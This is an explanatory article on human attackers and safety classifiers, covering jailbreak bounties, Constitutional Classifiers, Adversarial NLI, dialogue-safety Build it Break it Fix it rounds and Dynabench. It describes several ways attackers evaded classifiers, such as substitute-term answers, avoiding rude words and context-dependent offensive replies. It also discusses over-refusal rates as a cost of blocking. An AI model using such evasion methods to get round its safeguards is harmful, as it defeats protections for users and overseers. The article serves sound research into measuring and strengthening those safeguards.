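# Human attackers and safety classifiers: adversarial data collection and jailbreak bounties

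## What a safety classifier decides and how people test it

A safety classifier is a model that labels text as allowed or forbidden under a policy, so that a website or an AI system can block the forbidden text. Developers first used them to catch insults and hate speech in chat messages and social media posts. Companies now also use them with large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, to stop users from getting help with tasks such as making a chemical weapon.

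No classifier labels every message correctly, and people with a motive will look for the messages it gets wrong. Since 2017 researchers have paid people to look for those messages first. The paid attackers write text that fools the classifier, the developers retrain it on that text, and the attackers try again. This is adversarial data collection: asking people to write examples that a model gets wrong and other people get right. More recently companies have run jailbreak bounties, programmes that pay outsiders for defined kinds of successful attack on a safeguard. (A jailbreak is a way of prompting a language model that gets around its safeguards.)

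Successful attacks often become rarer in later rounds, but the reason is hard to determine. The classifier may have become better at telling harmful text from harmless text, or it may have learned to recognise the habits of the few dozen people who attacked it.

### Where the classifier sits

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two classifiers that the AI company Anthropic built around its Claude models. An input classifier checks the user's message, and an output classifier checks the model's answer as the model writes it. After each token (a word or a piece of one), the output classifier estimates how likely the full answer is to be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if that estimate passes a limit. The system checks this early because it cannot take back text that the user has already seen. Both classifiers are separate from the model's own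 training to refuse, so they still apply when a user gets around that training.

Each of these classifiers checks only half of the conversation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that attackers exploited this by getting the model to answer in substitute terms, so that the answer looked innocent without the question. The paper's remedy was an exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the message that prompted it.

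### The threshold

A classifier usually produces a score between 0 and 1, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which the system blocks. Call the score $s$ and the threshold $t$. Two error rates then depend on $t$:

$$\text{missed harms} = \frac{\text{harmful texts with } s \le t}{\text{all harmful texts}} \qquad \text{over-refusal} = \frac{\text{harmless texts with } s > t}{\text{all harmless texts}}$$

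Lowering the threshold catches more of the harmful text but also blocks more of the harmless text, and raising it does the reverse. Reducing both kinds of error at once requires a better classifier.

The first prototype that Sharma's team tested against attackers refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic. A later version, with a different policy that covered chemical weapons, added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, which is still 3,800 extra refusals a day on a service with a million conversations a day. For that version, the researchers tried many threshold combinations and kept the one that caught the most jailbreak attempts while false alarms stayed under fixed limits.

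How much over-refusal is tolerable depends on what happens after a block. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) built a filter for a story-writing model that was supposed to block any sentence in which a character gets hurt. They set the threshold at 0.174%, so even a very low score for injury was enough to block a sentence. At that threshold, their starting classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injurious sentences and blocked about a quarter of the harmless ones. Those unnecessary blocks did little harm, because the story model could write another sentence, and human raters found the filtered stories about as good as the unfiltered ones. Blocking a chemistry student's harmless question does more harm, because the student goes without an answer. An attack success rate is close to meaningless without an over-refusal rate beside it, since a classifier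 could stop every attack by blocking everything.

### Borderline cases

All this assumes that somebody knows which texts are harmful, which is easy for many texts. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's short public account of the work, gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. The company's written policy, or constitution, lists "explaining high-school chemistry" as permitted and "purifying restricted chemicals" as forbidden. These categories can overlap, because high-school chemistry includes methods of purification. Which category a question about distillation belongs to depends on the substance, the level of detail and the rest of the conversation, and no wording of the rule will anticipate every combination.

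"Hateful" is even harder to define. Brown (2017), in *What is hate speech?*, treats hate speech as a family resemblances concept, meaning that its instances share overlapping features but need not all have any one feature in common. According to the first part of that article, even hatred is not essential. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hate Speech* lists as an open question whether a dominant group can be a target. A developer has to take some position on this before anyone can label a message. Careful labellers will still disagree about some messages, which limits what can be learned from further rounds.

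A classifier's decision boundary is the line between what it allows and what it blocks. Any finite list of examples is compatible with many different boundaries, so two classifiers can agree on every training example and still disagree about a message that nobody thought to include. Boundary generalization is how well a classifier's boundary matches the intended category on borderline cases absent from training, and it is what a developer would most like to improve. Human attackers appeal to developers because they look for messages the classifier gets wrong, most of which a random sample of traffic would miss.

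### One round, step by step

A round starts with a fixed version of the classifier, called the model in the loop. A writer's assignment might be to write a hateful message that the classifier will let through, or a harmless one that it will block.

The writer then sees the model's answer, which is the main difference from ordinary data collection. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) used the procedure for natural language inference, the task of judging whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it, or does neither. Their writers saw the probability the model assigned to each label. Writers who failed to fool the model could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones, which let them learn where the model was weak.

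Other people then check the examples, because when the model disagrees with the writer, the writer may be wrong. Nie's team showed each apparent error to two people and brought in a third if they did not both agree with the writer. If the dispute remained, the team threw the example out. In the first round, the model disagreed with the writer on 29.7% of all examples, but verified errors made up only 18.3% of the total. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021), writers earned a bonus only for examples that fooled the model and then passed verification, which removed the reward for submitting a false label.

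The developers then retrain the model on everything collected so far, usually along with the original training data, and the next round targets the new model. Nie's team also kept in the training set the examples that the model had got right.

Some of the examples a round collects fool only one particular copy of a model. *Beat the AI* (2020) gathered reading-comprehension questions that a model had failed, then retrained the model on the same data from a different random starting point. The new copy answered 19.7% of those questions exactly right, though the original had answered none. Nie's team reduced this problem in later rounds by picking the opponent at random from several trained models.

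Jailbreak bounties work similarly, except that attackers try to extract forbidden answers from a guarded model, and verification means checking how much harmful detail an answer contains, usually by comparing it with what an unguarded model would write. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout its public demonstration in February 2025 so that participants could study a fixed target.

### The measures

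The most common figure is the validated model error rate, which Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, defined as

$$\text{validated model error rate} = \frac{\text{model errors that other people confirm}}{\text{all examples submitted}}$$

A model's error rate under attack depends on the attackers as much as on the model. Kiela's team warned against comparing error rates across tasks, since the interfaces and models differ. Comparing them across rounds is risky too. Nie and colleagues treated a falling rate as progress only if the writers' quality and the difficulty of the passages stayed constant, and often they don't. In the hate speech rounds of *Learning from the Worst* (2020), the attackers grew more skilled, so the falling error rate probably understated the model's improvement. Attackers who get bored or run out of ideas would make the improvement look larger than it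 was.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) describe an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. That probability depends on the goals attackers pursue, the conditions they work under, what counts as success and how researchers combine repeated tries. Two rates are comparable only if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing and each rate estimates its own probability accurately. How researchers combine tries can by itself change the result greatly. If one try succeeds 1% of the time and tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 tries is $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or about 39%, so two researchers could honestly report 1% and 39% for the same system.

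Held-out error is the share of wrong labels on a test set that nobody used for training:

$$\text{held-out error} = \frac{\text{test examples labelled wrongly}}{\text{all test examples}}$$

A single error rate can hide important failures, so missed harms and over-refusals need separate figures. Only 2.4% of the sentences in Ziegler's ordinary test set were injurious, so a filter that never blocked anything would have missed all of them and still had an error rate of 2.4%.

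Test results also depend on who wrote the test. If the test consists of examples that fooled a certain model, that model scores zero on it by construction. If the same people write the training and test data, their habits may also appear in both. Nie and colleagues reserved some writers for the test set only, and Cunningham's team tested classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from attackers whose work was never used in training. Those people were still attackers, and a test by people who never attacked the model is better evidence about cases nobody submitted.

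Time to first success is the number of tries or hours an attacker needs to get a first verified success. If each try succeeds independently with probability $p$, the expected number of tries is $1/p$. In *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (2021), writers trying to fool a model that answers questions about images needed about five tries and four minutes. For a whole bounty, the figure is often the shortest time any participant needed, which tends to drop as more people join, regardless of how good the classifier is.

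Cunningham and colleagues preferred a rate that adjusts for the amount of attacking:

$$\text{vulnerability discovery rate} = 1000 \times \frac{\text{high-risk vulnerabilities found}}{\text{red-teaming queries}}$$

Red-teaming means attacking a system on its developer's behalf to find its flaws. A high-risk vulnerability here is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The final system had one such vulnerability in about 198,000 queries, or 0.005 per thousand. This estimate is very uncertain because it rests on a single event. Even if the queries were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand.

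Sometimes the attackers find nothing. Suppose $n$ independent tries yield no success. The largest success probability $p$ still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, solves $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. For large $n$ this gives

$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Even 300 failures in a row are consistent with a true success rate of 1%. In Anthropic's first bounty, none of the 183 active participants found a universal jailbreak, which is a single prompting strategy that gets detailed forbidden answers to most questions in a domain. The bounty required answers to all ten of its questions. If each participant counts as one try, the upper bound on the success rate is about 1.6%, so up to sixteen of a thousand similar people with similar time might still succeed.

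One person's thousand variations on an idea are far from independent, so counting each query as a separate try to get a much smaller bound isn't justified. The bound also applies only to attackers like those who took part. For one of the systems that Cunningham's team tested, no bounty participant found an attack that got it to answer every question in detail, but experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools.

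### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A group of attackers submits 1,000 messages to a classifier, and 200 are validated errors. The developers retrain the classifier, and the same group submits another 1,000 messages. The developers also have a held-out test set of 2,000 ordinary messages from people who have never attacked a classifier. Finally, they hire a new group to attack the retrained classifier.

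| Measure | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Validated error rate, original attackers | 20% | 5% |
| Held-out error, ordinary messages | 4% | 3.5% |
| Validated error rate, fresh attackers | not measured | 18% |

The drop from 20% to 5% shows that the original group now has a much harder time fooling the classifier. Retraining probably fixed the weaknesses the group knew about, although fatigue would also produce a drop. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) raises the concern that annotators may focus on a few of a model's properties. If this group did, the 5% figure mostly reflects those properties.

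Errors on the held-out set fell from 80 to 70. That is a small gain at best, and chance could easily produce it if retraining fixed some messages and broke others. The round may still have worked, because most ordinary messages are far from the decision boundary and the old classifier already got them right. Ziegler's experiment had a similar result. After adversarial training, contractors with a software aid needed 26 minutes per successful attack instead of 13, while performance on ordinary text did not change.

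The 18% is worrying because it means that people with different ideas succeed almost as often as the first group did at the start. This suggests that the classifier learned the first group's tricks but little about the category. However, the table doesn't show how often the fresh group would have beaten the old classifier. If they had succeeded 40% of the time, 18% would be a large improvement. Researchers can test this by randomly assigning fresh attackers to the old or the new classifier without telling them which they have, as Ziegler and colleagues did with their contractors, day by day.

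None of the three figures measures boundary generalization on its own. To measure it, the developers would need borderline messages from outsiders, some allowed and some forbidden, with labels that several people confirm. Otherwise, a classifier that had only started flagging more messages could appear to have learned the category.

### What "saturation" can mean

People say that rounds have saturated when further ones bring little, and they use the word for at least three different observations.

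One is that attackers find fewer errors. The original group in the example is approaching this point, but the fresh group shows why this is weak evidence that few errors remain.

Held-out accuracy can also stop rising as the developers add rounds, which is more relevant to deciding whether to pay for another. The cause can still be hard to identify. The model may be too small to learn more, the new examples may resemble the old ones, or people may disagree about the correct labels for the test messages the model still gets wrong.

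A test set can also be called saturated when it no longer separates one model from another. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a test saturated only when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and near the highest level the test seems to permit. If the scores are indistinguishable but not near that level, they call this stagnation, which a new kind of model might end. A test can saturate while attackers still succeed easily. Kiela's team noted that models had outgrown GLUE, a popular collection of language tests, within a year, yet at least a third of people's submissions still fooled then-current models on each of Dynabench's first four tasks.

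Akhtar and colleagues judged nearly half of 60 language-model tests saturated, using an index based on the gap between the best and fifth-best scores:

$$S = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = \frac{\text{best score} - \text{fifth-best score}}{\text{standard error of the difference}}$$

An index near 1 means that the gap is small compared with the noise. The index depends heavily on how the researchers estimate the noise. They treat a test of $n$ items as if it had only $\sqrt{n}$, to keep very large tests from dominating. For a test of 10,000 items on which the best model scores 98% and the fifth-best 97.5%, this default gives an index of about 0.94, in their highest category of saturation, while using all 10,000 items gives about 0.003, in their lowest. When they compared the two methods, the ranking of tests barely changed but only 18% of tests stayed in the same category, so the ranking is more trustworthy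 than the headline share of saturated tests.

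## The first rounds: offensive messages and Adversarial NLI, 2017–2020

The idea of paying people to attack a language classifier came from computer security. In the Build It Break It Fix It contest, teams of programmers tried to write secure software, rival teams looked for security flaws in it, and the original teams fixed the flaws the rivals found. Language researchers adopted the breaking stage before they added the fixing stage.

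### Builders and breakers

Researchers usually test a language system on text much like its training data, where rare constructions hardly affect the score. In *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems*, Ettinger, Rao and colleagues (2017) adapted the security contest to test how systems handled those constructions. Builders entered programs that judged whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative. Breakers looked at the programs' answers on sample sentences, then wrote minimal pairs, each an existing sentence and a slightly altered copy. One of the organisers' examples changes "I love this movie!" to "I'm mad for this movie!", which a crude program might classify as negative.

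A pair "broke" a program if the program got one sentence right and the other wrong, since the breakers could then blame the failure on the words they had changed. Breaking a good program earned more than breaking a bad one. Team $j$'s score was

$$\text{score}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i \cdot \frac{b_{ij}}{n_j}$$

where $N$ is the number of programs, $a_i$ is program $i$'s accuracy on ordinary sentences, $n_j$ is the number of pairs the team submitted and $b_{ij}$ is how many of them broke program $i$.

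Each of the six programs broke on between 24% and 29% of the pairs. The two teams that altered sentences by hand, using ideas from linguistics, scored 31.2% and 28.7%, while the two that relied mainly on software to generate their pairs scored 19.3% and 7.5%. The organisers also found some of the breakers' own labels questionable, and recommended that outsiders check them in future. Nobody retrained the programs afterwards, so the contest didn't show whether training on the breakers' sentences could fix the weaknesses they exposed.

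In *Mastering the Dungeon*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) retrained their models over five rounds of data collection. They hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to teach a virtual dragon to follow typed commands in an adventure game. In each round, 30 workers wrote examples, and the researchers trained a separate model on each worker's examples. The workers whose models did best on everyone else's examples won a bonus, and all the examples went into a shared pool for the next round. Workers could see whether the current model already handled a command, but they had no reason to write the hardest commands possible, because examples too hard to learn from would have made their own model worse.

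The resulting model carried out 41.8% of test commands correctly, compared with 33.4% for a model trained on examples the researchers bought at a flat rate for the same total pay. Letting workers see the model's answers explains only part of this improvement. Accuracy fell to 40.2% when the researchers capped the number of examples per worker, and to 38.6% when they also hid the model's answers.

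The size of the gain also depended on where the test commands came from. With the capped version, the contest's data beat the flat-rate data by 7.5 percentage points on commands from the contest itself, but by 2.9 points on commands from an earlier pilot study, in which workers had described randomly generated actions.

### Three rounds against an offensive-language classifier

Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, applied the whole cycle to a safety classifier. They started from BERT, a language model that Google had released in 2018, and trained it on about 115,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, roughly a tenth of them offensive. On held-out comments the classifier caught 82% of the offensive ones, a figure called recall, which is one minus the rate of missed harms. Of the comments it flagged, 85% really were offensive, which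 is its precision. Dinan's team combined the two into a single score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The starting classifier's F1 was 83.4 out of 100. A classifier that catches no offensive messages at all scores zero.

The researchers then asked crowdworkers for messages they considered "not OK" but the system would mark as "OK". A message was OK if one could send it "in a friendly conversation with someone you just met online", and the researchers left the rest to the workers' judgement. Workers could earn up to five points per session, with two tries for each point, but the points weren't worth any money. Half the time, the researchers suggested a topic, such as bowling or Gouda cheese, to keep the messages varied.

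In the first round, the workers attacked the Wikipedia-trained classifier. In the two later rounds, a message had to get past both that classifier and the latest retrained one. Each round yielded 1,000 offensive messages, and for each one the team added nine harmless messages from recorded small talk. Two reviewers had approved each harmless message, but the paper mentions no comparable check on the offensive ones, which it describes only as clearly offensive. After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier on the Wikipedia comments and all the attacks so far. For comparison, they also trained classifiers on 3,000 offensive messages collected from workers who had no classifier to beat.

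Attacking became harder with each round. Workers averaged 4.56 points out of five in the first round, 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. The share of submitted messages that got through fell from 74% to 31% and then to 18%.

The table gives each classifier's F1 on each test set. The "ordinary data" classifier trained on all 3,000 comparison messages except those held back for testing.

| Test set | Original | Ordinary data | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
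|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 82.1 | 81.3 | 78.9 | 78.0 |
| Ordinary offensive messages | 68.1 | 88.0 | 83.0 | 85.3 | 83.7 |
| Round 1 attacks | 0 | 68.6 | 71.8 | 79.0 | 78.2 |
| Round 2 attacks | 0 | 31.8 | 0 | 64.4 | 62.1 |
| Round 3 attacks | 0 | 13.7 | 32.1 | 0 | 59.9 |

All the zeros are there by design, because a message counted as an attack only if those classifiers had missed it.

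The most informative comparison is between the classifier from after round 1 and the one trained on ordinary data, both tested on the round 3 attacks. Neither had trained on round 3 messages, and nobody had attacked either of them in that round. Of the 100 offensive test messages, the round 1 classifier caught 22 and the ordinary-data classifier caught 8, although the latter had trained on three times as many offensive messages. Training on attacks therefore helped the classifier catch later ones, but only modestly, since it still missed 78 of the 100.

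The final classifier scored higher, at 59.9, but it had trained on 800 other attacks from the same round and still missed half of the test messages. Nobody ran a fourth round of the same kind against it.

The retrained classifiers also raised more false alarms. On the ordinary test set of 300 offensive and 2,700 harmless messages, the final classifier caught 275 offensive messages and wrongly flagged 82 harmless ones. The classifier trained on ordinary data caught 256 and wrongly flagged 26. On Wikipedia comments, the published precision and recall imply that, for every 1,000 offensive comments, the final classifier caught about 45 more than the original but wrongly flagged about 205 more harmless ones. A likely reason is that the researchers never asked attackers for harmless messages that the classifier would block, and friendly small talk is a poor substitute for them.

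### How the attacks changed

The Wikipedia-trained classifier was good at spotting rude words, so the attackers mostly stopped using them. Dinan's team found words from a list of English obscenities in 18.2% of the ordinary offensive messages, but in only 2.6%, 1.5% and 1.2% of the attacks in rounds one, two and three. The word "not" appeared in 2.8% of the ordinary messages and in 9.8% of the third round's attacks.

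Annotators also read 100 ordinary messages and 100 first-round attacks without knowing which were which. They found figurative language in 19 of the attacks and 11 of the ordinary messages, and judged that 14 of the attacks and 8 of the ordinary messages required knowledge of the world. Bullying made up 60% of the ordinary sample but only 28% of the attacks, while messages aimed at a protected class made up 16% of the ordinary sample and 25% of the attacks.

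The researchers then changed the format, showing workers part of a conversation and asking for an offensive reply that the final classifier, which read only one message at a time, would let through. The average score went back up from 1.6 points to 2.89, and 77% of the submitted replies got past the classifier. A reply telling someone to go ahead and do it, for instance, looks harmless unless the reader knows that the person had asked whether to hurt themselves. A new classifier that also read the conversation reached an F1 of 66.4 on these replies, against 59.0 for the same design without the conversation. Seven years later, Anthropic introduced exchange classifiers because attackers had exploited a similar weakness.

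### Adversarial NLI

Nie and colleagues, including two members of Dinan's team, applied the method on a much larger scale to natural language inference, the task of judging whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it, or does neither. One of their passages describes the German industrialist Eduard Schulte as one of the first people to warn the Allies about the Holocaust. The statement that Schulte warned the Allies follows from the passage, and the statement that he spoke English does neither. In the first round, a writer submitted the statement that he was the only person to warn them, which contradicts the passage, but the model answered "neither".

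The writers received a passage and the label their statement had to have. Assigning labels fixed the one-sidedness of the offensive-language rounds, because writers pushed the model towards every kind of mistake across the dataset. Writers who fooled the model explained why they thought it had failed, and earned a bonus if the checkers agreed with their label.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
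| Model attacked | BERT | Several RoBERTa models | Several RoBERTa models |
| What it had trained on | Ordinary data | Ordinary data, round 1 | Ordinary data, rounds 1 and 2 |
| Source of passages | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, news, fiction, transcripts, how-to guides |
| Training examples collected | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 |
| Test examples collected | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Validated model error rate | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
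| Average tries per passage | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Average seconds per validated error | 199 | 355 | 284 |

"Ordinary data" here means SNLI and MultiNLI, two large sets of inference examples that people wrote without trying to fool a model. From the second round on, it also included FEVER, a set of factual claims paired with evidence. RoBERTa is a stronger successor to BERT.

The error rate more than halved between the first two rounds, but the drop can't all be attributed to the adversarial examples. The researchers also replaced BERT with a better model and raised the limit on tries per passage from five to ten. The higher limit may have added failed tries on difficult passages to the count. Rounds 2 and 3 are easier to compare because the type of model and the limit stayed the same. On Wikipedia passages alone, the rate fell from 8.1% to 6.9% after the researchers added about 45,000 training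 examples. The slight overall rise in round 3 came from the new kinds of passage.

### Why the attacked model scores near zero

The development and test sets, which researchers use for tuning and final scores, contained only examples that the model got wrong and whose labels the checkers confirmed. Examples the model answered correctly could go only into the training set, and nobody checked their labels. Examples on which the checkers overruled the writer also went only into training.

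Let $f$ be the attacked model and $V$ the set of submitted examples $x$ with a correct label $y$. The test set is then

$$T_f = \{(x, y) \in V : f(x) \neq y\}$$

By definition $f$ gets every item in $T_f$ wrong, however good it is. Another model $g$ will score

$$\Pr\big(g(x) = y \mid f(x) \neq y\big)$$

which measures how often $g$ is right where $f$ is wrong. Suppose writers submit 1,000 sound examples, two models each fail on 100 of them, and 60 of the failures are shared. The two models are equally good. If the researchers build the test from the first model's failures, the first scores 0% and the second 40%, and if they had put the second model in the loop the scores would be reversed.

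BERT scored 0.0% on the first round's test, as expected. In the later rounds, the writers faced a model picked at random from several RoBERTa models, so any one of them could get some items right. The RoBERTa models attacked in rounds 2 and 3 scored 19.3% and 20.4% on those rounds' tests, well below the 33% expected from guessing. The writers had mostly found weaknesses that all the models shared.

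This makes it hard to compare models. After training on the first round's examples, BERT scored 32.6% on the second round's test, while RoBERTa, trained on the same examples and a little more ordinary data, scored 19.3%. BERT looks better on that test, but on MultiNLI, which involved no attack on either model, RoBERTa led by 90.9% to 86.3%. Even after both models were trained on all three rounds, they were only nearly level on the later tests, with RoBERTa at 48.9% and 44.4% and BERT at 48.3% and 43.5%. Researchers later disputed whether tests built this way are fair. These tests are more informative about a model nobody attacked, such as XLNet, which Nie's team also trained on everything. Its scores of 67.6%, 50.7% and 48.3% support the claim that later rounds were harder.

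### What training on the attacks improved

BERT is also useful for seeing how far each round's examples carried over to the next, since nobody attacked it after the first round. These are its accuracies in percent:

| BERT's training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 | 86.7 |
| Plus round 1 | 44.2 | 32.6 | 29.3 | 86.3 |
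| Plus rounds 1 and 2 | 57.3 | 45.2 | 33.4 | 86.3 |
| Plus all three | 57.2 | 49.0 | 46.1 | 85.6 |

Training BERT on the first round's examples added 3.7 points on the second round's test and 0.5 on the third's. On those two tests, the big gains came only when BERT trained on examples from the same round. These results probably understate how much the early rounds helped, because the second round's test excluded everything that a RoBERTa model trained on the first round could answer. The test therefore largely left out what both models had learned from the first round.

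The paper reports record scores on SNLI and MultiNLI, but the adversarial examples added little to RoBERTa's results. RoBERTa scored 92.6% and 90.8% after training on those two datasets alone, already above the earlier published scores, and 92.6% and 91.0% after training on all the data. A further experiment provides stronger evidence that the adversarial examples help. The researchers replaced part of the ordinary data with adversarial examples, keeping the total size equal. Accuracy on ordinary tests changed by at most half a point, while accuracy on the three adversarial development sets rose by between 9 and 28 points.

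Other researchers had published "stress tests", which use rules to generate sentences that contain a particular difficulty. Adding the adversarial examples to RoBERTa's training data raised its accuracy on numerical reasoning from 62.1% to 80.6%, and on antonyms by four to five points. Its accuracy changed by less than one point on negation, word overlap, sentence length and spelling errors. The gains on numerical reasoning and antonyms are the paper's strongest evidence of improvement on cases no attacker had written.

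Some of the improvement on the adversarial tests came from learning the writers' habits. Nie's team used some writers only for the test set and called the resulting difference in scores negligible. Before training on any adversarial examples, RoBERTa scored 32.8% on the full test set and 33.7% on the part by these writers. After training on them, it scored 53.7% and 49.7%. It gained 20.9 points overall but 16.0 on the test-only writers, so roughly a quarter of the gain did not carry over to new people, even though they had followed the same instructions and attacked the same models.

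Nie's team also trained a RoBERTa model on the statements alone, without the passages. It should have only been able to guess, yet it scored 46.3% and 42.8% on the second and third rounds' tests, against 48.9% and 44.4% for a model trained with the passages. The researchers concluded that the tests were so difficult that the passages hardly helped. The scores could also mean that much of what RoBERTa learned from those rounds was how people phrase false statements, for instance with more negations. The team acknowledged in a footnote that some bias of this kind remains.

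### Which kinds of attack worked

For *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020) had a linguistics expert tag all 3,200 development examples to find out what the writers had exploited. The work took several hundred hours. The expert chose from 40 tags and applied a tag only if the feature it described helped decide the label. A second expert tagged 200 of the examples, and the two agreed 92% of the time on broad categories and 75% on finer ones.

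Around 60% of the examples in each round required reasoning beyond the text, such as knowing that Australia is in the southern hemisphere. Basic inferences, a category that includes negation, comparison and word meaning, rose from 31% of examples in the first round to 50% in the third. Numerical examples fell from 41% to 39% and then to 20%.

Figures from Williams and colleagues indicate that the larger drop in numerical examples came from the change of passages, since Wikipedia articles tend to open with dates. They suggest that the dip in the second round may have come from the model learning arithmetic and the writers moving on. Of the 2,200 examples based on Wikipedia, 39.7% were numerical. Subtracting the first two rounds leaves about 80 numerical examples among the 200 Wikipedia examples of round 3, or 40%, about the same share as at the start. Numbers were therefore still as common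 in the Wikipedia examples that beat the model, even though it had gained 18 points on the numerical stress test. The model may have learned the simple patterns that a rule can generate without learning what people could come up with.

Overall, the models had the most trouble with examples that required working out which person or thing a phrase referred to. The RoBERTa models tended to make the same mistakes, so Williams's team suggested collecting examples against a more varied set of models.

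The expert disagreed with the official label on only 2% to 3% of the examples and thought that about 3% had more than one defensible answer.

### The dataset since 2020

GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI published in 2020, did little better than chance on Adversarial NLI. *Lost in Inference* (2024) found that none of the models it tested, even the largest, scored above 70%. Current models may do better, but comparable scores for the leading models of 2025 and 2026 are hard to find.

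The missing 30% may not all be model errors. *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) cites the 2024 work's conclusion that models' apparent errors on inference questions are mostly on ones where people may disagree too. This can't fully explain the Adversarial NLI results. Individual checkers agreed with the writers' labels 84% to 86% of the time, about the same as for SNLI, on which models were already scoring above 92% in 2019.

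Nie's team had meant the collection to continue indefinitely, with a new round whenever models caught up, and the Dynabench platform later took up that plan. The three original rounds have become a fixed test. *Dispersion Loss Counteracts Embedding Condensation and Improves Generalization in Small Language Models* (2026), for example, uses the second round to evaluate small models. *VAULT* (2025) automates the collection itself. One language model writes the adversarial statements, and an example counts only if three others agree on the label. This is far cheaper than hiring people, but other models, rather than other people, now check the labels, and those models may share a mistake.

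Adversarial NLI examples have also been used in a safeguard. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) uses inference models to filter out hostile commands hidden in text that an AI system reads. Of the three models tested, two were trained on Adversarial NLI among other datasets and the third only on MultiNLI, going by their names. All three performed about equally well, so the adversarial examples brought no obvious advantage in this use.

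## Dynabench and the hate speech rounds, 2020–2022

The plan to keep adding rounds to Adversarial NLI required a permanent platform. By late 2020, researchers at Facebook AI Research and several universities were running Dynabench, an open website where people attack current models and researchers collect the results.

### A standing contest

Kiela and colleagues argued for Dynabench by pointing out that models were beating the human score on new language tests within a few years, yet the same models failed on simple examples that researchers wrote to catch them out. They proposed replacing fixed tests as the standard with repeated rounds in which people attack the best available models. The share of attempts that succeeded would serve as the score, and the examples would become training and test data for the next round. They also argued that once a model runs in a critical system that people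 interact with, its worst performance matters more than its average.

Besides the model's answer, a writer on Dynabench can call up a display of the words that most influenced it. The team hoped to attract professional linguists, and expected them to fool models far more often than crowdworkers had. The site opened with four tasks:

| Task | Rounds | Examples | Validated model error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
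| Natural language inference | 4 | 170,294 | 33.2% |
| Question answering | 2 | 36,406 | 33.7% |
| Sentiment analysis | 3 | 19,975 | 35.0% |
| Hate speech | 4 | 41,255 | 43.9% |

The inference task's first three rounds came from Adversarial NLI, and a fourth had just started against two differently designed models at once. Question answering, in which a model picks the answer out of a passage, took its first round from *Beat the AI*. In sentiment analysis, a model judges whether a sentence is positive, negative or neutral. Some writers on that task invented sentences and others edited sentences from real reviews, and the edited sentences were more varied. *DynaSent* (2020), which describes the task's first two rounds, explains that the experiment was motivated by a worry that individual writers find a strategy that works and repeat it.

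Kiela's team took the error rates as proof that language processing was "far from solved", but the rates are hard to reconcile with the underlying papers. None of Adversarial NLI's rounds had an error rate above 20%, and those rounds supplied all but about a thousand of the inference examples. Even if the thousand or so new examples had all fooled the model, the combined rate would be about 10%, so errors must have been counted differently in the two papers. For hate speech, *Learning from the Worst* reports a rate of 36.6% for the same 41,255 entries, and neither paper explains the difference.

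### Objections to a moving test

Kiela's team conceded that people trying to fool a model write unnatural text. Their remedy was to mix attacks with ordinary examples in both training and testing, and to give writers real sentences to start from.

They also expected writers to concentrate on one weakness at a time, so a model might improve on the newest problem and get worse on an older one. They recommended testing on every earlier round, perhaps with more weight on recent ones. They wrote that any bias that came back would disappear "in the limit" because writers would exploit it again. They offered no proof, and researchers later modeled repeated rounds mathematically to find out when such a process keeps improving.

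Examples that fool today's model may also be useless against a future model with a different design. Kiela's team suggested attacking several varied models at once, but admitted that this didn't guarantee the examples would stay useful. They were less worried about comparing scores across years, because machine translation contests already changed their test sets regularly and researchers had coped.

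Another problem was that adversarial examples cost more. An example cost about \$0.50 to write and check for SNLI, \$0.64 for MultiNLI and close to \$1.00 for Adversarial NLI. The price tends to rise as models improve, because more attempts to fool them fail. The team called the approach a bet that each adversarial example would be worth more to researchers than an ordinary one.

### Four rounds of hate speech

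Of the four tasks, only hate speech involved a safety classifier. Bertie Vidgen of the Alan Turing Institute and three colleagues ran its rounds between September 2020 and January 2021 and described them in *Learning from the Worst*. They hired 20 annotators instead of using crowdworkers. They trained the annotators, paid them £16 an hour and held daily meetings. Two experts in online hate supervised the work.

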